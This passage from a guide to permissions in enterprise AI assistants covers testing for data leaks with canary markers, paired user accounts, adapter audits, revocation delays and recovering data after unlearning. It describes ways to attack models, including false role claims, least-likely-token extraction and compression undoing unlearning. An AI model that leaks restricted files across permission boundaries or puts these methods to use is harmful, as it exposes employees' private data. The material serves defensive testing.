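Official guidance doesn't yet settle these questions. In May 2026, *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* found that risk frameworks from NIST and the International Organization for Standardization acknowledge new authorisation problems in AI but leave the details to technical standards, which don't yet exist for multi-agent systems. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a common standard for logging in to online services, published a white paper on agent identity in 2025. A separate proposal, OIDC-A, would extend that standard so that a service could verify which agent is making a request and the chain of delegation behind it.

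Until such standards are ready, a company has to make its own decisions for each agent. It should start with the audience, because that determines which files are safe to use. Suppose Ben wants an agent to post an update in the sales channel every Monday morning.

1. **Who will read the output?** Ana, Ben and Chen read the channel, so the agent can safely use the handbook, the playbook and the price list. It should not have the restructuring plan, even though Ben may read it.
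2. **Whose authority will the agent use?** The job runs when nobody is logged in, so it needs a service account, and the account belongs on the access lists of those three files only. If employees could ask the agent questions directly, it should use each employee's delegated authority.
3. **What may it do?** It needs to read three files and post in one channel. It doesn't need to send email, browse the web or change who can read the channel. A separate program can hold the agent's passwords and add them to approved requests, so that the agent never sees them.
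4. **May it hand work to other agents?** If so, each agent should receive the original requester's identity and no more permission than the agent before it. Data should travel separately from instructions.
5. **What happens to information it combines or remembers?** Every note in its memory should keep its label, and ordinary software should compare that label with the current readers of the channel before each post. If a new contractor joins the channel and may not read the price list, the next update has to leave out the prices.
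6. **Who may approve an exception?** If Ben later wants the update to mention Leeds, the request should go to Ana as the owner of the plan, with the exact wording and the names of everyone in the channel. The agent should not be able to post that sentence until she has replied.

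## Testing the boundary and handling changed permissions

After a company sets its permissions, filters and agent limits, it has to test whether they work. It can plant invented facts in its files, ask the AI about them from different employees' accounts, and see where they turn up. It then has to repeat some of these tests whenever somebody loses access to a file, because copies of the old permission may remain in several places.

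### Planting markers

For each security domain, the tester writes a document containing an invented fact, called a marker or canary. The tester gives the document the domain's normal access list, and the system indexes or trains on the document as usual. A marker for the restructuring plan might be "Project Heron moves the archive to Hull on 19 September". The fact should be impossible for a model to guess and harmless if it leaks.

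*ContextLeak* (2025) uses three kinds of marker: a random string of 64 characters, a false statement, and a string of rare word fragments. Software can easily search for a random string, and a model would almost never produce it by chance, but a model that summarises a document will probably leave the string out. A false statement can survive a summary or a translation, although somebody has to judge whether the answer conveys it. It makes sense to plant both a random string and a false statement.

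For a fine-tuned model, the tester can also measure memorisation too weak to show up in answers. Segal and colleagues inserted a phrase of seven random words 30 times into the training data for each access level, then compared its probability with that of other random phrases. A score of $s$ means only one in $2^s$ such phrases is more likely than the planted one. A score of 10 puts the planted phrase in the top 0.1 per cent, while a score near 1 suggests the model didn't memorise it.

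A search for a marker's exact text can miss leaks through paraphrases and related hints, so *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) also records whether the marker reached the model. In one test, two small models received a permitted document and another customer's restricted document in the same prompt. With no defence, the marker appeared in three of 16 answers. It appeared in nine when the prompt put boundary lines around the documents and described them as data, and in none when software removed the marker before it reached the model.

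Sixteen answers are too few to show that boundary lines make leaks more likely, but the marker was still in the prompt, so the model could repeat it. In a retrieval system, the log of passages sent to the model is therefore better evidence than the answers alone.

### Asking as two users

The tester next asks the same question from two accounts. Ben, who may read the restructuring plan, and Chen, who may not, both ask where the archive is going. The tester compares four things:

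| Compare | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Answers | The marker, or a paraphrase of it, reaches Chen |
| Refusals | The wording shows that a restricted file exists |
| Citations | The title of a restricted file appears among the sources |
| Response times | The system takes longer when it has to skip restricted passages |

If Ben doesn't get the marker either, Chen's failure to get it isn't evidence that the permissions work. *MemArena* (2026), a test of assistants that remember personal information, ran into this problem. Assistants withheld protected facts because they didn't have them, not because they applied the permissions. In a check of one search method, the record containing the protected fact was missing from the top ten results for 76.7 per cent of 73 questions. An assistant like this could start leaking protected facts once its search improved.

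The tester should therefore write questions that closely match the planted documents. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) does this to detect whether a service trains on its customers' private documents. The auditor opens an account, uploads marked documents, asks questions designed to retrieve them, and checks that the replies mention details from them.

Chen should also ask the assistant about a project that doesn't exist. If it replies "I can't discuss that" about Project Heron but "I found nothing" about an invented Project Osprey, anyone comparing the replies can tell that Heron is real.

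Before attributing a leak to the assistant, the tester needs to know what the access lists allow. AWS's *Amazon Quick now supports permission verification for ACL-enabled knowledge bases* (2026) describes a tool in Amazon's workplace assistant that lets an administrator enter a user's email address and see whether that person can open a particular document.

The test files should include unusual permissions, such as nested groups, files that don't inherit their folder's access list, and very long access lists. Microsoft says its Azure AI Search service supports up to 1,000 permission entries per SharePoint file and may not enforce any beyond that.

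### Changing a restricted file

Markers detect text that moves from a restricted file into an answer. Non-interference is a stricter requirement that the file have no effect on anything Chen can observe. To test for it, the company can build two copies of the system that are identical except for the restructuring plan. In the second copy, the plan is three times as long and lists Bristol for closure instead of Leeds. The company then uses Chen's account to ask both copies the same questions.

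If the search is exact, both copies should retrieve the same passages in the same order and cite the same files. The wording of the answers is harder to compare because models choose words partly at random, so the tester has to ask each question many times.

Suppose the answer mentions Manchester in 30 of 100 runs on the first copy and 55 of 100 on the second. If the plan had no effect, the difference between the two rates would have a standard error of

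$$\sqrt{0.425 \times 0.575 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{100} + \tfrac{1}{100}\right)} \approx 0.07,$$

where 0.425 is the overall rate. The observed difference of 0.25 is about 3.6 times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But a tester who compares hundreds of words will find some large differences by chance. Running the same comparison on two truly identical copies shows how many to expect.

With a fine-tuned model, the company has to train both versions, preferably several times each, because training is partly random. This is expensive, so a small company might do it only for its most sensitive files.

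This test can't find leaks that come from combining sources. Chen's assistant could infer the Leeds closure from room bookings and travel records, whatever the restructuring plan contains. To find those leaks, the tester needs a list of subjects that the assistant may not discuss with each audience, and questions that might lead it to discuss them.

### Questions that are harder to filter

A system that passes tests with direct questions may fail with less direct ones. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of ways to protect retrieval systems, cites a company confidentiality filter whose recall fell to about 74 per cent when users didn't name the project they were asking about. The tester should therefore ask about Project Heron both by name and through descriptions such as "the archive move" and "the September relocation", in every language the staff use.

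Long conversations test what the system carries forward. Chen might spend 20 messages on ordinary sales work before asking about the archive, then ask for a summary of everything the assistant has seen. In another test, Ben has an agent save a note about Heron, and Chen asks about it the next day in a new session.

Some test questions should require both permitted and restricted files. For example, Chen could ask how the price list will change once Heron is complete. The assistant should answer from the price list without using the plan or revealing that it left something out.

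### The audit game

Jayaraman and colleagues describe a more formal test for models with separate adapters. The auditor may log in as any user, which an ordinary employee can't do. The game has five steps:

1. The auditor logs in as a user with one set of domains, such as sales, and asks a question about sales.
2. The system checks the login and answers with the sales adapter.
3. The auditor logs in as a user whose domains don't overlap with the first user's, such as one with access only to payroll, and asks the same question.
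4. The system answers with the payroll adapter.
5. The auditor measures how much better the first response fits the sales data. If the difference exceeds a set threshold, the system passes.

One way to measure the difference is the researchers' Domain Distinguishability Index, which uses membership inference. In their experiments they varied the game slightly. They switched on the adapter for one domain and gave the model texts from that domain's training data, called members, and texts from another domain, called non-members. An attack gave each text a score $s$, for instance according to how probable the model found it. The main version of the index is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member:

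$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Pr[\,s(\text{member}) > s(\text{non-member})\,],$$

with ties counted as half. A result of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that the attack separates the two groups perfectly. In privacy research, a successful membership attack is bad news, but here a high score is the aim because it shows that each adapter has learned its own domain.

The researchers tried five attacks on each of five collections. The table gives the lowest and highest average scores for users with one domain.

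| Collection | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, questions on weapons | 0.98–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| GPQA, graduate science questions | 0.95–1.00 | 0.97–1.00 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 0.98–0.99 | 0.98–0.99 |
| RCV1, Reuters news | 0.93–1.00 | 0.94–1.00 |
| PubMedQA, medical articles | 0.77–1.00 | 0.88–1.00 |

PubMedQA has no natural departments, so the researchers used software to sort its articles into ten groups by similarity. The groups still have much in common, and an adapter trained on one also predicts the others fairly well.

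The choice of attack made a large difference on PubMedQA. With Llama, four attacks scored between 0.77 and 0.90, while the fifth, which compares the model's probabilities with those of a reference model, scored 1.00. On a stricter measure that allows only 1 per cent of non-members to be wrongly flagged, the simplest attack identified 16 per cent of members and the reference attack identified 98 per cent. The adapters were the same each time, so a low score may only mean that the auditor chose a weak attack. Jayaraman and colleagues acknowledge that the index is only as good as the best possible attack.

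### What a high score proves

A high score shows that the adapters differ and that the system switched on the expected one, but the sales adapter could still contain payroll data.

Suppose somebody puts one payroll record, Ana's salary, in the sales folder before training. The auditor tests the sales adapter on sales texts and 1,000 payroll records. Even if the adapter assigns Ana's record a higher probability than every sales text, only one in 1,000 of the comparisons changes, and the score falls from 1 to 0.999. The score still rounds to 1.00, although Chen may be able to extract Ana's salary.

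An auditor looking for leaks should therefore turn on Chen's adapters and instead compare real payroll records, as the members, with invented records in the same style that no adapter has trained on, as the non-members. The score should now be close to 0.5, because Chen's adapters shouldn't have trained on either group.

A single leaked record may not show up in an average over 1,000 records, so the auditor should also test planted markers one at a time. Neither comparison covers an answer that reaches Chen through a cache or an agent's memory. The auditor has to test for that through the finished assistant.

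### How many trials are enough

Even a test that finds no leaks leaves some uncertainty. Suppose each question has the same unknown probability $p$ of causing a leak, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no leak in $n$ questions is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

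If the true leak rate were higher than this limit, fewer than 5 per cent of tests would find no leaks. The last column below shows how many leaks a day the limit would allow if employees asked 10,000 questions a day.

| Trials with no leak | 95% upper limit | Leaks a day still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | 1,700 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

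Most published tests are small. *Securing the Agent* (2026) tested each version of its system with 300 questions that crossed departmental boundaries, and counted a leak whenever the search returned at least one unauthorised passage. Even if none of the 300 questions caused a leak, the true leak rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

*Protection Is Not One Event* reports that checking permissions inside the database engine reduced leaks between customers from 0.2 per cent to zero in 1,000 queries. The numbers alone are weak evidence of an improvement, because a test of 1,000 queries would find no leaks about 14 per cent of the time even if the true rate were still 0.2 per cent ($0.998^{1000} \approx 0.135$). The better reason to trust this control is that the database never returns the forbidden rows. The survey adds that leaks quickly reappear when the permission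 data is wrong.

The formula also assumes independent trials. If a tester asks 100 questions 30 times each, the test is closer to 100 independent trials than 3,000, because a system that handles a question safely once will probably do so again.

### Why random trials don't limit an attacker

The upper limit applies only to questions like the ones in the test. If one wording in a million makes the assistant reveal the payroll every time, a random sample of 3,000 questions has a 0.3 per cent chance of including that wording. An employee who discovers it can use it every day and share it with colleagues.

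A low violation rate on ordinary questions is weak evidence that a system will resist deliberate attacks. With Zhang and colleagues' activation method, for example, false claims of a role succeeded more than ten times as often as ordinary questions caused violations, although the two rates use different measures.

The company should have testers try to break the system, and should record how many attempts they made and how much time they had. A result such as "two testers found no leak in five days" doesn't prove the system is safe, but it shows what kind of attack the system has withstood. The company should rely more on controls that keep restricted text away from the model, because then no prompt can make the model repeat it.

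### What to test on

Companies rarely publish their internal files along with the permissions, so Segal and colleagues used film reviews and recipes instead, and other researchers have used exam questions or invented companies.

Klisura and colleagues criticise tests that describe roles and permissions only as short text labels, because a model can seem to respect such labels and then fail on detailed rules. Their test uses real database permissions, but they randomly chose which tables and columns each role could see, so a salary column was no more likely to be restricted than a list of product names.

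These collections are also usually tidier than a company's files. They tend to divide neatly by subject and seldom include forgotten links, groups inside groups, or the same secret in 40 emails. Good results on recipes are therefore weak evidence of how a system will perform on a company's shared drive.

The company can run a better test by copying its real sites, groups and access lists into a separate system and filling the files with invented text. The test then covers the company's awkward permissions without exposing real secrets to the testers. The invented text won't reproduce the way real secrets recur across departments, so the company should also plant a few markers in the live system.

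### Following one withdrawn permission

A system that passes every test can start leaking when permissions change. Suppose Ben stops working on the restructuring, and Ana removes Ben from the plan's access list at 9:00 on Monday. Withdrawing a permission is called revocation. The file server refuses Ben's next request for the plan, but Ben may still be able to get its contents elsewhere.

| Place | What may still give Ben access | How long it can last |
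|---|---|---|
| Source | An access token issued before 9:00 | Until the token expires |
| Search index | A copy of the old access list | Until the next successful update |
| Answer cache | An answer based on the plan | Until the entry expires |
| Adapter | An adapter trained on the plan | Until the system assigns Ben a different one |
| Agent memory | A note still labelled {Ana, Ben} | Indefinitely, unless software checks the current list |
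| Saved answers | Emails, downloads and chat histories | Indefinitely |

An access token lets a program keep working without asking for permission each time. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) points out that when a token expires after a fixed time, the possible damage grows with the speed of the agent holding it. An agent that takes 20 actions a minute with a token valid for an hour could take up to 1,200 actions after its access is revoked. If the token expired after 50 actions, the agent could take at most 50, however fast it worked. The paper also warns that analyses treating revocation as instant underestimate the damage.

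How long a permission change takes to reach the search index depends on how often the system copies permissions from the source. Gumloop, which sells tools for building AI agents, says its system typically copies sharing settings every hour. Microsoft says a preview feature in Azure AI Search picks up permission changes to individual SharePoint files each time the indexer runs successfully. If a run fails and nobody notices, the old permissions stay in place.

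Group memberships can also be out of date. According to AWS, Amazon's Bedrock knowledge bases determine a user's groups from previously collected data. If Ben had access to the plan through a group, removing him may not affect searches until the next collection. In its Amazon Quick documentation, AWS advises administrators to remove recycled identities from access lists. If Ben leaves the company and a new employee gets his email address, that person could inherit his access.

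Some delay in applying permission changes may be acceptable. Microsoft (2026) describes a customer that accepted a limited delay because its content wasn't very sensitive. An hour is too long when the content is a restructuring plan or the user has been dismissed. In those cases, the company can have the system check a short list of urgent revocations before every answer, or check each retrieved passage against the source's current permissions before the model sees it.

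Delays can also add up. Suppose the index updates hourly and the cache keeps answers for 24 hours. At 9:59, Ben asks about Leeds, and the outdated index lets the system answer from the plan. The cache may then repeat that answer until 9:59 on Tuesday, almost 25 hours after the revocation. The system can avoid this by checking that the reader may still open every source behind a cached answer before each reuse.

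Agent memory has the same weakness. The label {Ana, Ben} was correct when the agent wrote its note, but it doesn't update when the source files' permissions change. If the note also records which files it came from, software can check their current access lists whenever somebody requests the note.

*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested five agent-memory systems by storing a withdrawn company policy alongside its replacement and asking an ordinary question. No system enforced the withdrawal in every case. Some never recorded it, some recorded it but didn't expose it to the application, and others exposed it but still returned the old policy. The tests covered outdated facts rather than user permissions, but a system that can't reliably stop using a withdrawn record is a poor place to enforce a withdrawn permission. The paper proposes checking every record when an agent reads it.

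Saved answers are the hardest to deal with, because revoking access can only prevent new disclosures. The company can delete Ben's chat history and restrict the documents an assistant wrote for him, but it can't remove a printout or what he remembers.

The company can measure these delays with a marker. It removes a test user from the plan's access list, then asks about Project Heron as that user every minute through search, chat and each agent until the marker stops appearing. The longest time any of them takes is the real revocation delay. The test should cover removal from a group as well as from the file's own list, because the two changes can take different routes through the system.

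### Taking a file out of a model

How hard it is to revoke access to a trained model depends on how the company trained it. If each domain has its own adapter, the system stops using the plan's adapter for Ben and keeps using it for Ana. If each employee has an adapter trained on all their permitted files, Ben now needs one trained on the handbook and the sales files. Chen already has that adapter, so Ben can use it immediately. Otherwise, the company would have to train a new one.

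If Ana and Ben share one model trained on four files, including the plan, Ben has to stop using it altogether until the company trains another.

Sometimes the company has to remove a file for everybody, for instance because it should never have been in the training data. It then has three options:

| Method | What it achieves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the adapter | Removes everything that adapter learned | Users also lose what it learned from other files |
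| Retrain without the file | Produces an adapter the file never influenced | A new training run for every adapter that used it |
| Unlearn the file | Makes the model less likely to reveal it | Traces may remain |

Deletion and retraining work only if the company finds every affected adapter, including merged ones and backups. If each employee has a separate adapter, the company would have to retrain all four to remove the handbook.

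Unlearning changes an existing model to make it behave as if it had never trained on certain data. Many methods reverse ordinary training on the text to be forgotten, so the model becomes less likely to produce it, and use other text to preserve the model's remaining abilities. This takes less computation than retraining, but it changes the model for every user, so it can't remove the plan for Ben and keep it for Ana.

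*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether private information can be recovered after unlearning. The researchers invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, blood type, postcode and social insurance number. They used LoRA adapters to make two models, with seven and eight billion weights, memorise all of it. They then applied five unlearning methods to selected details and tried to recover those details.

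After one of these methods, the seven-billion-parameter model answered questions about the selected postcodes with nonsense. But the method had made the correct characters extremely unlikely. The researchers knew that Canadian postcodes alternate between letters and digits, so they picked the *least* likely letter or digit at each position and recovered about 97 per cent of the postcode information. Another method had trained the model to reply "I don't know", but when the researchers allowed only valid years as answers, the model gave almost all the birth years correctly.

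A model retrained without the selected details showed no such recovery, so the information came from traces left by unlearning rather than lucky guesses. However, the postcode test covered only five people, and the score counted matching characters instead of complete postcodes. The attack also needs the model's internal probabilities, which Chen wouldn't see in a chat window but someone who can download the adapter would have.

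Compressing a model may also undo unlearning. Companies often store weights with fewer bits to save memory, and this rounding can erase the small changes that unlearning made. *DurableUn* (2026) found that forgotten content could return when a model with a LoRA adapter ran at 4-bit precision. In Hu and colleagues' tests, compression alone recovered little forgotten content, but it helped when combined with their other attacks.

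Newer methods resist compression better. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits, and in *RepSelect* (2026), compression and further training on harmless text raised the probability of the forgotten answers by at most 0.1 points. Further training on text related to the forgotten subject was at least as strong as any other attack tested. Results are less clear in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), where the score for remembered facts from news articles rose from about 19 to 29 at 4 bits, while the score for books fell.

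A company that tests unlearning should include a control. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which covers models that also handle images, counts an improvement on forgotten facts as recovery only if the model doesn't improve equally on other comparable facts. Otherwise, a general change in the model could be mistaken for recovery. The examples used to attack the model must also differ from those used to measure recovery, or the test may teach the model the answers again.

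A model that withstands these attacks may still contain the information, since each test covers only some of the possible attacks. If the payroll is in the sales adapter, the company should switch that adapter off at once and retrain it from the correct files. Salespeople can use the base model and ordinary search in the meantime. Unlearning makes more sense when retraining is too expensive and everyone who can still use the model was allowed to read the file.
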